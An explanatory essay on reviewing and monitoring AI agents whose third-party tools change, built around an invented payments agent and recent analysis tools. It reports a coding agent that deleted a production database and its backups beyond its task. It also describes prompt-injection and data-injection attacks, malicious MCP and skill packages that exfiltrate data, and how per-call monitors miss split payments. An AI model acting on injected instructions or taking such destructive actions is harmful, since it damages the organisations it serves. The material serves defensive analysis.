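# Static design review and runtime monitoring for AI agents whose tools change daily

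## What is being checked, and what each kind of check can see

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop. A tool is a function or service outside the model, such as a mail sender or a database query. Tools let a model move money, delete records and send documents to strangers, so organisations that run agents check them. A static design review analyses the agent before deployment, without running it. Runtime monitoring observes the agent's actions as they happen, and is called enforcement when it can block them.

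Static design review and runtime monitoring both concern the agent's configuration, which is everything that determines what the agent can do at a given moment: the model, the prompts, the workflow, the tools and their versions, the permissions, and the policies (rules stating which tool calls to allow, deny or send to a person). Engineers borrowed both kinds of check from ordinary software, where a program mostly stays the same until its owner releases a new version. That assumption holds less well for agents, because other companies own much of the configuration and can change it on any day. These changes cause drift, a growing difference between the configuration somebody reviewed and the one now running.

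### How an agent comes to call a tool

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a cycle in which the operator's application, not the model, runs the tools. The application sends the model a request and a list of tools, each with a schema for its inputs. The model replies with an answer or with a structured call that names a tool and gives its arguments. The application runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the conversation back. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call. The model works from the schema and the returned results, and never receives the tool's code.

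The useful point in this cycle for a check is between the request and its execution, when ordinary software holds the complete call, including its arguments, and nothing has happened yet. A monitor that blocks calls has to run at this point. Not every tool allows this. Anthropic runs web search and a few other tools on its own servers, where several calls can finish before any response reaches the operator, who usually gets a record of completed calls.

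Many tools come from third parties through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for how agents discover and call tools that servers offer. When the MCP project released the current version in July, it reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The agent's software requests a server's list of tools, and the server returns a definition of each one, with a name, an input schema, usually a plain-language description, and sometimes annotations about how the tool behaves. The MCP specification requires client software to treat those annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

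The MCP standard does not specify who decides whether a tool call should go ahead. Microsoft, which has built a policy checker for MCP, points out that anyone can host a server, that tool definitions go straight to the model, and that the protocol has no built-in step for checking a call against policy before it runs. Operators who want that check have to add it.

### The payments agent, and what changes around it

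The example used throughout is invented. A finance team runs a payments agent that reads invoices from a shared mailbox, looks up suppliers, schedules payments and posts a note to the team's chat. Its developers drew the workflow as a graph of steps and arrows. Payments over €10,000 wait for a person's approval, and invoices without a purchase order number go to a side branch, where the agent asks for the number in chat. The agent connects to 20 tool servers, most of them run by other companies, and on most days somebody adds or updates a tool.

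The team writes the prompts, the workflow and the policies, and these change only when the team edits them. It has less control over the model. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, a model ID names one fixed snapshot, but the shorter aliases for some older models move to the newest snapshot. The request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around a model can also change while the ID stays the same, occasionally with small visible effects. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists updates in June, August and October to the model behind the name "chat-latest", which the company advises against using in production. On September 25 OpenAI also fixed an image-encoding bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna without changing the model names, and recommended that customers who send images rerun their evaluations. After the fix, a payments agent that used one of those models to read scanned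 invoices was not quite the agent the team had tested, though it probably read some invoices better.

The Model Context Protocol specification allows a server's set of tools to change over time. A server can send a notice when its list of tools changes, but only to clients that have subscribed. If the server's owner rewrites a tool's code but keeps its name and description, the list stays the same and there is no list change to report. OpenAI warns that servers "may update tool behavior unexpectedly". The agent may also be working from an old list. OpenAI's interface does not fetch the list again while an earlier copy remains in the conversation, and the company recommends keeping that copy there for speed. Developers can restrict the agent to tools they name, which blocks new tools but not a changed tool that keeps its old name.

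Most such changes do no harm. GitHub (2026) moved its MCP server to the new protocol version a few days before the official release and told users that they did not need to do anything. A harmful change looks much the same to the finance team. Postmark, an email delivery company, described how somebody published an MCP package under its name, built up trust over 15 versions, and in version 1.0.16 added code that secretly copied outgoing emails to an outside server. The package's entry in OSV, a public vulnerability database, dates from September 26, 2025 (*MAL-2025-47604*, 2025). A team that approved the working mail tool in version 1.0.15 and took updates automatically then got the malicious version. The model could not detect the change because it never receives a tool's code.

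An agent's configuration can change even within a single run. Since October 30, 2026, developers using OpenAI's hosted agents have been able to replace the tool list during a session, and changes to MCP servers take effect at the next model call.

### All paths, or the one path taken

*Static and dynamic analysis* (Ernst, 2003) contrasts the two kinds of check for ordinary programs. Static analysis builds a model of the program and reasons about everything that might happen when it runs. There are too many possible states to examine one by one, so the model leaves out detail, and any conclusion must hold whatever the missing values are. Such a conclusion can be true but weak. For a function that returns the absolute value of a number, the analysis may establish only that the result is never negative. Dynamic analysis runs the program and records the exact values and path, but it doesn't guarantee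 that the next run will resemble those observed.

A review of the payments agent leaves out details such as the text of every email, the account number on every invoice and the model's choice at every branch. The reviewer therefore assumes that the model may take any branch, so the result covers even runs that nobody has thought of. If every path through the graph from the mailbox to a large payment passes the approval step, no run of that graph will make a large payment without approval. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026), which describes a tool that checks agent workflows in this way, adds that the guarantee lapses once the graph changes, unless somebody checks it again.

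The same caution produces false alarms. Suppose the graph has an arrow that bypasses the approval step for transfers between the company's own accounts, and the program's code never lets an emailed invoice take it. A check that reads only the graph will still report a path from the mailbox to an unapproved payment. Xavier and colleagues accept such false alarms in their method, which explores every path the arrows allow, including those that branch conditions rule out in practice.

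All this assumes that there is a graph to check. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes workflows that developers fix in advance from workflows that the language model generates as it runs. When the model generates the workflow, a reviewer has little more than the tools and the permissions, and must assume that any tool can follow any other. If each of the 20 servers offered ten tools, there would be 200 tools and 39,800 ordered pairs of different tools, and the next tool to arrive would add 400 more pairs. Most of those pairs are harmless and many will never occur. Static review works best on agents whose developers have given up some flexibility by fixing workflows in advance.

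### A loop with no exit

In the side branch for invoices without a purchase order number, the agent posts a question in chat, reads the reply, and should then schedule the payment. The developer forgot the arrow from the reply step to the payment step. The only arrow left goes back to the question and was meant for unclear replies, so every invoice that enters the branch loops forever.

A reviewer can find this without any invoices by starting at the finish, following the arrows backwards, and marking every step from which the agent can still reach the finish. The question and the reply stay unmarked, although the agent can reach both from the start, so they form a trap. Xavier and colleagues give a similar case, a brainstorming workflow whose agents take turns endlessly because no path leads to the end.

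Monitoring is poor at catching this fault. If the regular suppliers always quote their order numbers, months may pass before an invoice enters the branch, and until then there is nothing to observe. When one does, each step is a permitted chat message. A step limit would end the run, but only after the agent had asked the finance team the same question fifty times, and somebody would still have to work out which arrow was missing.

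### An account number planted in an invoice

Now an attacker who knows one of the company's suppliers sends an invoice in that supplier's name. The amount is plausible and the layout is right, but the account number belongs to the attacker. The agent reads the invoice, finds the supplier, schedules the payment and posts its note.

No arrow is missing from the design this time. The malicious invoice takes the same path as an honest one, and a reviewer sees the account number only as a text field that could hold anything. Kim and colleagues call this malicious data injection. The attacker supplies bad data but no instructions, and the harm comes when the agent uses the data in a sensitive operation. Their examples include attacker-supplied values for financial parameters.

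A monitor can read the actual call, including the supplier, the amount and the account number. It can compare the account number with the one on file and hold the payment if they differ. It needs a trustworthy record for this, because the call by itself looks like any other payment, and a rule that checks only the amount would let it through. The comparison also has to happen after the model generates the call and before the application makes the payment, which may be a very short interval. Software that reads the logs afterwards can only report a payment that has already been made.

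Some harm is visible only across several calls. An attacker could split a €12,000 invoice into two of €6,000, each of which would pass under the approval limit. Microsoft acknowledged in April 2026 that its checker judged calls one at a time and did not yet detect when a series of individually allowed calls was harmful as a whole.

The review still has a part to play, if the reviewer asks a different question. Security engineers speak of sources and sinks. A source is a place where sensitive or untrusted data enters, and a sink is a place where that data could do harm. The shared mailbox is an untrusted source, because anyone can write to it, and the supplier database is a sensitive one. The payment scheduler, the mail sender and the chat tool are sinks. A reviewer cannot know which invoice will be false, but can see that data flows from the mailbox to the payment scheduler with no comparison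 of account numbers on the way, and the team can add that step before any attacker turns up. (Following the data itself while the agent runs is the job of taint tracking, which has its own section below.)

The attacker could also have written instructions into the invoice, such as a note saying that the supplier has changed banks and the assistant is authorised to update its records. That would be prompt injection, in which instructions planted in content the agent reads steer it away from the user's task. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a real example from 2025, an email written as a routine follow-up about restructuring documents. Its list of tasks included submitting an employee's name and address to a supposed compliance system. In testing, the attack worked against ChatGPT half the time when the user asked it to research the day's emails about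 a new employee process.

Nothing in such a message is obviously an attack, and OpenAI reports that filters that classify incoming text as malicious or ordinary do not usually catch well-developed attacks. A filter would have to recognise a lie, often without the context to do so. The company therefore tries to limit what a deceived agent can do, an approach that depends heavily on controls at the sinks.

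### Counting the errors

Every check makes two kinds of mistake, and the same few numbers describe them for all checks. In the invented example below, a monitor judges 1,000 payment calls, 20 of which are harmful.

| | Harmful calls | Harmless calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Let through | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the check flags or blocks, here 49 out of 980, or 5%. The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that it lets through, here 4 out of 20, or 20%. Recall is one minus the miss rate, or 80%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 16 out of 65, or about 25%.

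Three of every four alarms in this table are false, even with a false-positive rate of only 5%, because harmless calls outnumber harmful ones by 49 to 1. If only 2 of the 1,000 calls were harmful and both error rates stayed the same, precision would drop to about 3%. Precision measured on a test set full of attacks is therefore a poor guide to precision during an ordinary week in a finance department.

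False-positive rates are harder to calculate for design reviews. Xavier and colleagues calculate the precision of their checks as the share of reported defects that are real, which works because someone can judge each report. A false-positive rate also requires a count of the harmless cases that the review did not flag, and it is unclear whether to count steps, paths, or whole workflows.

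## Reviewing the workflow before deployment

A reviewer who checks an agent before deployment lists its parts, draws its workflow as a graph, labels the steps, checks the graph, follows data from sources to sinks, and turns the remaining hazards into requirements. Software can now do most of the graph work in seconds, but people still have to decide what the agent must never do, which takes much longer.

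### Listing the parts

The list covers the agent's whole configuration and its shared state, where one step leaves data for another. *Agents as Software* (2026), a research agenda on agent reliability, lists much the same items. It also describes a gap that a reviewer finds only by reading two of them together. A workflow may require the user's confirmation before an irreversible action, but the prompt never tells the model when to ask for it.

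The reviewer should write down what each credential allows, which is often more than the step needs. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how a coding agent trying to fix a configuration error deleted a company's production database and its backups. The agent's credential allowed far more than the task needed, and no step required human confirmation. If the payments agent looks up suppliers with a database login that can also edit their bank details, the reviewer should record that edit access, even if the lookup tool's name sounds harmless.

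### Getting the graph out of the code

The graph should come from the code, because a diagram drawn in a design meeting goes out of date. This is difficult because agent frameworks hide the connections. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a research agent that can search the web and hand its task to an operations agent, which has an email tool. The program defines this handover as an item in a list of settings, not as a function call, so an ordinary code analyser misses it.

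AgentFlow recognises 143 constructs in five agent frameworks. It traces each name back to its definition and builds a graph of agents, prompts, models, tools, memory and approval rules. Wang and colleagues compared it with two earlier extractors on 60 projects. AgentFlow finished 59 and recovered a median of 17 nodes and 28 connections per project. Agent-Wiz recovered a median of 4 nodes and no connections. Agentic Radar recovered a median of 2.5 nodes and 2 connections, and failed on 29 projects. These counts don't show that AgentFlow's graphs are correct, but reviewers need connections to check paths through a workflow.

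The code does not determine whether the research agent will search, hand over, do both or do neither, so AgentFlow includes every transition that the program permits. Chen and colleagues likewise include every option when the options are known in advance, and they assume that a connection is unsafe when they cannot work out where it leads.

### Labelling the steps

Chen and colleagues built APSIS, a static analyser that converts workflows from six frameworks into one common form. A workflow in this form has five components, written W = (V, E, Σ, κ, λ):

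- V is the set of steps.
- E is the set of edges (the arrows). Each edge has a type: data, control, conditional branch, tool binding, handoff between agents, or link to a subflow, which is a workflow embedded in another.
- Σ is the set of channels, the named slots of shared state. Each channel has a reducer, a rule for merging values that several steps write at the same time.
- κ gives every step a kind, such as agent, tool, router or human checkpoint.
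- λ attaches labels about behaviour, for instance that an input is mandatory or that a step's role is to coordinate other steps.

APSIS also records how the framework schedules steps, since the same drawing can behave differently in two frameworks.

A plain drawing of boxes and arrows leaves out each channel's merge rule, which can cause errors even when all the arrows are correct. Suppose the finance team adds a check for duplicate invoices that runs alongside the supplier lookup, and both steps write their result to a channel called "status". If the channel keeps only the last value, "supplier found" can overwrite "duplicate", and the agent pays the invoice twice.

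Agentproof, the workflow checker by Xavier and colleagues, can also mislabel steps. It identifies human steps in LangGraph, a popular framework, by looking for "human" in their names. It would mistake a step called "manager_approval" for a model call and wrongly report a missing approval. It would also mistake a model step called "humanise_text" for a human step, which is more dangerous. Xavier and colleagues acknowledge that the naming rule is brittle and plan to read LangGraph's own markers for pauses instead. Until then, reviewers should check by hand every step the tool labels as human.

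### Checking the payments graph by hand

The payments agent had a loop with no exit, because its developer forgot the arrow from the chat reply to the payment. Suppose the developer has now added that arrow. The graph looks like this:

| Step | Where it can lead |
|---|---|
| Read invoice | Look up supplier |
| Look up supplier | Order number present? |
| Order number present? | Yes: Amount over €10,000? No: Ask in chat |
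| Ask in chat | Read reply |
| Read reply | Clear: Schedule payment. Unclear: Ask in chat |
| Amount over €10,000? | Yes: Approval. No: Schedule payment |
| Approval | Approved: Schedule payment. Refused: Post note |
| Schedule payment | Post note |
| Post note | Finish |

Every step can now reach the finish, so the old fault is gone. The next check is for paths that reach a sensitive tool without human approval. Xavier and colleagues test this by deleting all human steps from the graph and searching from the start. If the search still reaches a sensitive tool, such a path exists. With "Approval" deleted, the search reaches "Schedule payment" along the path for invoices with an order number and a small amount. Small payments are meant to take this path, so the alarm is false.

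The team's actual rule is that no invoice may reach payment without passing the amount check. The reviewer deletes that check, "Amount over €10,000?", and searches again. The search finds a path from the invoice to payment through the supplier lookup, the order number, the chat question and the reply. This alarm is real because a €40,000 invoice without an order number can be paid without anyone's approval, and a supplier could exploit that by leaving the number out. The developer opened this gap when repairing the loop. If the new arrow leads to the amount check instead of the payment, the same search stops at the reply.

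No graph check will find the next flaw, because the graph is correct and the error is in the code behind one of its steps. The code for "Amount over €10,000?" compares the number on the invoice with 10,000 and ignores the currency. The agent therefore pays an invoice for £9,900 without approval, even though it is worth more than €10,000. A unit test with that invoice would find the error.

Agentproof runs six checks on a graph: whether the exits are reachable, whether every reachable step can reach an exit, whether any step lacks an outgoing arrow, whether all arrows out of a router have conditions, whether a human step exists, and whether each tool step declares its tools. An optional, stricter version of the human check searches the graph with the human steps deleted.

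Xavier and colleagues also check rules about order, such as "after drafting an email, get a human review". Their program turns the rule into a small state machine with states such as "idle", "waiting for review" and "violated", then checks every combination of workflow step and machine state that the arrows allow. The search is quick because a workflow with 12 steps and a rule with two states have at most 24 combinations.

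Rules like these need their own review. Xavier and colleagues define the email rule so that it fails only if a second draft comes before any review. A run that drafts one email, sends it without review and stops therefore satisfies the rule. Another of their examples is meant to make deployments depend on approval, but it requires the approval to come after the deployment.

Agentproof's developers tested it on 18 workflows that they had written and given typical mistakes. Five had structural defects and ten lacked a human step. The test shows that the tool finds such faults, but it does not measure how common they are in practice. The order check also found a missing review that ten random runs of the same workflow had not exposed. The structural checks took about a tenth of a second on graphs of 5,000 steps, which are far larger than any in the test.

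### Six kinds of workflow bug

Chen and colleagues collected 861 fault reports that developers had filed on the public issue trackers of 13 frameworks. They judged 783 of them to be workflow bugs, meaning faults in how the steps fit together. From 31 of the reports they derived six categories and wrote 12 detectors for them. Each detector is a list of conditions on the representation above. When all of them hold, APSIS reports the step, edge or channel that a developer has to change.

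Chen and colleagues illustrate the detector for runaway loops with an incident in which a loop between agents ran up a bill of $47,000 for a job that should have cost $50 at most. In their version, a research step leads to an analysis step, which leads to a verification step, which always leads back to the analysis. APSIS first works out which steps can reach which others. Analysis and verification can reach each other, and no other step can both reach them and be reached from them, so the two form a strongly connected component. APSIS then looks for a valid exit from this group, finds none, and reports the loop. Some visual builders accept only a special loop step as a valid exit, while in other frameworks an arrow leading out of the cycle is enough.

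The table shows how well APSIS did on each of the six categories. "Structure only" means Chen and colleagues switched off the detectors that use the behaviour labels.

| Category | What goes wrong | Recall, structure only | Recall, full | Precision, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled and runaway workflows | A required step can never start, or a loop never ends | 24% | 81% | 94% |
| Broken data handoffs | A step sends data of a type that the next step does not accept | 79% | 84% | 100% |
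| Misrouted dispatch | A router names a step that does not exist, or a branch leads nowhere | 64% | 88% | 81% |
| Corrupted shared state | Parallel steps overwrite each other's results, or a step reads too early | 31% | 81% | 93% |
| Unwired subflows | An embedded workflow never receives an input it needs | 77% | 85% | 92% |
| Role and interrupt violations | A coordinating step holds tools of its own, or approvals come in the wrong order | 78% | 89% | 89% |

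The test set had 135 buggy workflows from the reports, each paired with its repaired version. APSIS flagged 84% of the buggy ones and 8% of the repaired ones, for a precision of 91%. It took a median of 0.7 seconds per workflow, fast enough to run at every change.

Without the behaviour detectors, recall fell to 50%. That is higher than the survey suggests, because Chen and colleagues estimated there that about three quarters of workflow bugs can't be seen from the topology (the pattern of steps and arrows) alone. The difference may be partly because their structural detectors also use declared data types. A simpler baseline, which adapted the code analyser CodeQL to read the graph, found 17% of the bugs. The exact share missed depends on what counts as topology, but a checker that uses only steps and arrows will miss at least half of these bugs.

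Results will probably be worse in ordinary use, for two reasons. First, Chen and colleagues kept only bugs that leave a trace in the graph, so the 84% covers only bugs that a tool of this kind could find in principle, which excludes the currency error above. Second, half the workflows in the test were broken. If only one in ten had such a bug and the error rates stayed the same, precision would drop from 91% to about 54%.

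The alternatives did worse on the same test. The frameworks' own validators accepted all 135 buggy workflows. Three language models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4), asked to review the source code, caught 77% to 88% of the bugs but also flagged 49% to 67% of the repaired versions. When they also had to name the right category of bug, their recall fell to 39% to 44%. Newer models may do better.

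APSIS also found 36 previously unknown bugs in 21 public repositories, which is perhaps more persuasive than the benchmark. Maintainers fixed 33 and confirmed the other three. One bug was in an example from NVIDIA's agent toolkit, where parallel steps each summarise part of a batch and write to the same list. Because the list had no merge rule, larger batches could lose a summary or crash, though small ones worked. Developers copy examples like this into their own products. Chen and colleagues do not report how many false alarms they discarded in this search, so its precision is unknown.

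### Loops that only the model can end

The repaired payments graph can still loop forever, because the agent stops asking its question in chat only when the model judges a reply to be clear. A reachability check passes this loop because an arrow leads out of it, but nothing forces the model to take that arrow.

*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents IAL-Scan, a checker for loops that keep triggering model calls, tool calls or other costly actions without an effective bound. A limit on turns, a timeout or a budget counts as a bound if it covers the whole loop, but an exit that depends on the model's output does not. For example, limiting an inner agent to five turns does not bound an outer loop that can restart that agent indefinitely.

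Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 public repositories. It reported 74 loops, and two reviewers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects, a precision of 92%. The static analysis alone had a precision of only 20%, since 272 of its 340 candidates were false. A language model then filtered the candidates. In three runs on the same candidates, it kept 68, 64 and 60 of the real loops, so a team could run the same review twice and get different answers. A smaller model kept only 41. The total number of loops that IAL-Scan missed is unknown, though Hou and colleagues found seven by checking other tools' alarms.

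The false alarms left after the sorting all came from loops whose limit the analyser had not detected, such as a framework's default limit. The simple fix for the payments agent is to have ordinary code count the questions and pass the invoice to a person after the third.

### Following the data and reading the permissions

Besides checking the order of steps, a reviewer has to trace data from sources to sinks. Wang and colleagues do this with a query on the AgentFlow graphs. The query reports a risk when prompt text can influence an agent, the agent can reach a sensitive tool, and the text can enter that tool's arguments. It found such routes in 238 of 5,399 projects (4.4%), and the tool at the end of the route most often sent data outside the system.

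The payments agent needs a route like this because an invoice has to influence the payment. The reviewer needs to know whether anything on the route constrains the data. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) gives an example of three tools that all run a system command. The first passes the agent's input straight to the command. The second overwrites the input with a fixed value first, so the input has no effect. The third accepts only commands on an approved list. A scanner that searches for dangerous commands flags all three alike.

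Cui's tool, AgentSecGraph, collects the evidence that separates such cases: where the input comes from, whether it reaches the operation, and what guards stand in between. On 67 repositories, it found 23,866 sensitive operations in 51 minutes on a laptop. It found evidence that a source influences the operation in 41% of them, and signs of a guard in 13%. These findings are candidates for inspection. Cui reproduced 22 behaviours through controlled tests and source checks. One was a confirmed vulnerability, one is still awaiting disclosure, and existing guards or conditions of use made the other 20 acceptable. The 22 are not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate, but they suggest how much work remains after an automatic trace.

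The tracing also works less well on the operations that most distinguish agents from other software. AgentSecGraph linked a source to 84% of the operations that write files, but to only 11% of calls to external tools and 2% of browser actions. A payments agent acts mostly through external tools, so a report that shows no flow is weak evidence that none exists.

AgentSecGraph recovered no evidence about privileges in this run, since these often depend on how somebody deploys the agent. Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Audit*, cover some of this ground by reading configuration files as well as code. Their scanner parses nine formats of MCP configuration and flags overly broad file access, servers from unverified sources, missing authentication and exposed passwords or keys. Other rules look for agents that run with administrator rights. (Scanners that examine the third-party packages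 themselves belong to the next section.)

Zhang and colleagues tested Agent Audit on 22 samples with 42 known vulnerabilities. It found 40 and raised 6 false alarms, all from harmless MCP settings. Two general-purpose scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, found 10 and 11 with no false alarms, but neither found any of the vulnerabilities in MCP configurations. Agent Audit scanned 22,000 lines of code in under a second. Its 95% recall is probably optimistic for other code, because Zhang and colleagues built both the scanner and the benchmark, and the benchmark has only 42 vulnerabilities. Agent Audit also follows data only within a single function. If one function of the payments agent reads the invoice and another builds a database query from it, the scanner can't trace the data from the first to the second.

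### From hazards to requirements

All these checks require someone to decide first which tools are sensitive, which steps need a person and which flows are unacceptable. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which safety engineers use in aviation and other high-risk industries, is a systematic way to make these decisions. It treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every component works as designed. *RL-STPA* (2026) lists its steps: define the losses to prevent, diagram who controls what, identify control actions that could be unsafe, work out why they might occur, and derive constraints that prevent them. Much of the last step is mechanical because, as *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) explains, a constraint on the system is a hazard restated as a condition to avoid.

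For the payments agent, one loss is that the company's money goes to a criminal. The hazard is a payment to an account that does not belong to the supplier. The control action is the call to the payment scheduler, which is unsafe when the account number comes from the invoice and nobody has compared it with the supplier's record. Reversing the hazard gives the requirement that the agent pay only accounts on file. Software can enforce this with a specification that allows the call if the account number matches the stored one and otherwise sends it to a person.

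*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a calendar agent that resolves scheduling conflicts. In the example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails colleagues the reason. No attacker is involved, and each tool works as intended. The paper derives two specifications from such cases: an email must not contain event details that are private from its recipient, and every change to an event must be followed by one email to each participant.

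Doshi and colleagues sort specifications by whether the software should block a flow, require it, allow it without asking, or ask the user to confirm it. Users then have to confirm only the doubtful cases, which matters because people who face too many prompts stop reading them. The scheme needs labels on tools and data, showing for example that an event title is private or that a tool writes to the outside world. MCP does not require such labels, but Doshi and colleagues propose that it should.

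The evidence is a small formal model of the calendar agent, checked with Alloy, a program that searches all possible runs up to a set length. Alloy quickly found a leak of private data when the model lacked the policies, but found none once they were added. Safe runs, such as moving a meeting and notifying everyone, remained possible. This shows that the specifications are consistent with each other, but the check assumes that the labels are correct and does not measure a detection rate for a real agent.

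The main drawback of STPA is the staff time it requires. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) calls it rigorous but labour-intensive, and describes a tool in which language models help with the analysis. The paper also applies STPA to the tool, since a model that overlooks a hazard is itself a danger. A finance team could not repeat the whole analysis every time one of its 20 servers changed, but it could keep the list of losses and go through only the new control actions. A new mail tool, for example, adds another way for data to leave the company without changing the losses that the company fears.

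### When the model picks the next tool

Everything above assumes that developers set the arrows in the workflow graph in advance. If the finance team gives the model all its tools and tells it to deal with the invoices, the model can call them in any order, and the graph is just one model step with arrows to and from every tool.

The checks flag almost everything on this graph. The model can reach the payment scheduler, the mail sender and every other sensitive tool without an approval. The whole agent is one loop that runs until the model ends it. Text from any source can reach any sink, because all of it passes through the model's context. These alarms are correct, since the design does permit all of this, but they would be the same for any agent with the same tools, so the team learns nothing from them that it couldn't have learned from the tool list.

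A reviewer can remove the warnings by assuming that the model behaves well. *Lean4Agent* (2026) makes such an assumption explicit in its formal proofs about workflows. Each model step has a contract, which states what must hold before the step and what should hold after it, and the proof assumes that the model can meet the contract. This helps find steps that would not fit together even if the model made no mistakes. It does not protect against prompt injection, which tries to make the model break its contract.

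Reviewers can also check which tools an agent may use together without specifying their order. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) describes a system that combines the restrictions on all the requested tools before a session starts. It then either issues a pass that expires after a set time or refuses the request and explains why, and further checks follow while the agent runs. If a tool that reads untrusted mail and a tool that pays money can never share a session, nobody has to prove anything about their order, but the payments agent needs both.

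Defining more of the workflow in code is the better approach. Chen and colleagues point out that an agent that organises its work through free-form prompting may loop, skip a required step or act before checking a precondition. They add that a fixed graph around the model prevents much of this. Doshi and colleagues argue for narrow agents with one task, because nobody can write precise safety requirements for an assistant that does everything.

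In the payments agent, the model would read the invoice and phrase the question in chat. Ordinary code would compare the account numbers, apply the €10,000 limit and call the payment scheduler, which the model could no longer access. An instruction hidden in an invoice could then distort what the model reports about that invoice, but could not make it call the scheduler directly. Within a single step of the graph, the model could still choose freely among a few tools that only look things up.

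A workflow fixed before deployment is less flexible. Someone has to anticipate cases such as credit notes, part payments and invoices in two currencies, and any case nobody anticipated goes to a person. A finance department may well accept that, but the loss of flexibility is often too great for open-ended research, where the agent is meant to find its own way.

A fixed workflow also helps with daily change, but only partly. A new tool on one of the 20 servers stays out of the workflow until a developer draws an arrow to it, and that edit can trigger the graph checks again within about a second. But if the owner of an existing tool rewrites its code, the arrows don't change and every graph check still passes.

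## Checking third-party tools by reading them and by running them

The graph checks use only each tool's label, so somebody has to inspect the tool itself before it joins the workflow. Suppose a colleague finds, on a public marketplace, a skill that compares suppliers' monthly statements with the company's payments. A skill is a package of instructions and code that an agent loads, usually a folder with an instruction file and a few scripts. The agent follows the instructions and runs the scripts with whatever access it already has, which for the payments agent could include the supplier database and the mail sender.

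The team can read the package, or run it in an isolated environment and record what it does. Researchers who used both methods on the same packages found that the two mostly flagged different ones, so it is worth using both.

A skill's own list of tools is not much help. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) profiled 6,309 skills from two marketplaces. Skill authors can list tools in a header field, but only 770 of the 6,061 skills with a readable header did so, and 457 of those lists left out something the package could do. In at least one major agent, even an accurate list doesn't restrict the skill, because the field only turns off confirmation prompts for the tools it names. Popularity was a poor guide too. The share of skills with signs of a threat fell as downloads rose on one marketplace but showed no trend on the other.

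### Reading the package

The simplest scanners search for patterns, such as code that collects passwords, downloads and runs another program, or sends data to an outside address. These searches are fast and give the same answer every time. However, legitimate software also does all these things. Such operations therefore call for inspection but do not establish malicious intent (*The Devil Wears Markdown*, 2026). The statement skill, for example, has to read payment records and may have a good reason to contact a bank's server.

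Pattern rules also work badly on ordinary prose, which contains much of the harmful content. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) labelled 632 vulnerabilities in skills they had confirmed as malicious, 84% of them in the written instructions. Many scanners therefore also give the text to a language model and ask what an agent following it would do.

Reviewers need to read a tool's instructions and code together. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a PowerPoint skill whose instructions told the agent to run a backup script after every edit. The script uploaded the presentation to an outside server. A backup step looks normal in the instructions, and many legitimate scripts upload files, so a reviewer has to connect the two to see the leak.

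SCS, a scanner built by Zhao and colleagues, connects a skill's instructions to its scripts in three stages. First, a language model translates each instruction into simple operations, such as reading a file or sending data to an address. The scanner then joins these operations to the scripts in a single graph. Finally, fixed rules trace data through the graph and report dangerous routes, so most of the security judgement doesn't depend on the language model. On 234 skills, half of them malicious, SCS caught 95% of the malicious ones and flagged 24% of the harmless ones, averaged over five language models.

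### Running it in a sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated environment with no real credentials and a controlled network connection. In a typical run described in *MalSkillBench* (2026), the tester gives the agent a request that matches the skill's advertised purpose and records every process the agent starts, as well as any processes those start. The record leaves out traffic to the agent's own model provider, which would occur even without the skill.

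Planted secrets make the record easier to interpret. Liu and colleagues put fake API keys and login keys in each sandbox and watched for anything that sent them out. A skill that compares statements has no legitimate reason to send a login key anywhere. *MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to MCP servers. It places unique markers in files, settings and tool inputs, calls the tools, and searches for the markers in whatever the model would see. At least one marker came back in 12 of the 33 servers explored this way. A returned marker isn't always a fault, since an error message that repeats the user's own input also counts.

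The tester also needs to know what the agent does without the skill, because agents routinely open files and run commands. *SkillSentry* (2026) runs the same task twice from matching starting states, once with the skill and once without. It reports a violation only if the skill caused an effect that goes beyond what the skill advertised. If the payments agent reads the payment records in both runs, there is nothing to report. If the agent contacts an unknown address only when the statement skill is present, somebody should investigate.

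Many packages will not run without extra work. Tan and colleagues tried to start servers from 91 code repositories and completed a basic scan of only 35. Most of the others failed while building or starting up. The successful scans took a median of about three seconds, so most of the time this method requires goes into getting difficult packages to start.

### Two methods, two lists of suspects

Pandey and colleagues read all 6,309 skills and ran all but three. To read a skill, they had a language model examine every file and score the package for malicious intent, with four fixed checks for things such as hard-coded passwords. To run a skill, they had an agent use it in a sandbox, and usually a model from a different company scored the recorded session. Each method flagged any skill that scored at least 0.5.

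Reading flagged 303 skills and running flagged 44. Only 11 skills were on both lists, so reading alone flagged 292 and running alone flagged 33.

None of these counts is of proven attacks. Pandey and colleagues had not finished reviewing the flagged skills by hand, and they do not report precision. About a third of the skills with any sign of a threat contained offensive security tools, which have legitimate uses. Such a skill looks dangerous when read but may do nothing to its user during an ordinary task, which probably explains part of the 292.

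The 33 are even harder to interpret. Most skills ran once, with no comparison run, so the agent's normal behaviour may have caused some of the flags. The flags from running the skills covered only three patterns of threat, and the researchers already knew that two of them produced false alarms. The verdicts were also somewhat unstable, matching 84% of the time when the researchers scanned 89 skills again. Several of the paper's authors work for Metano Labs, which built the scanner, and nobody outside the company has evaluated the scanner.

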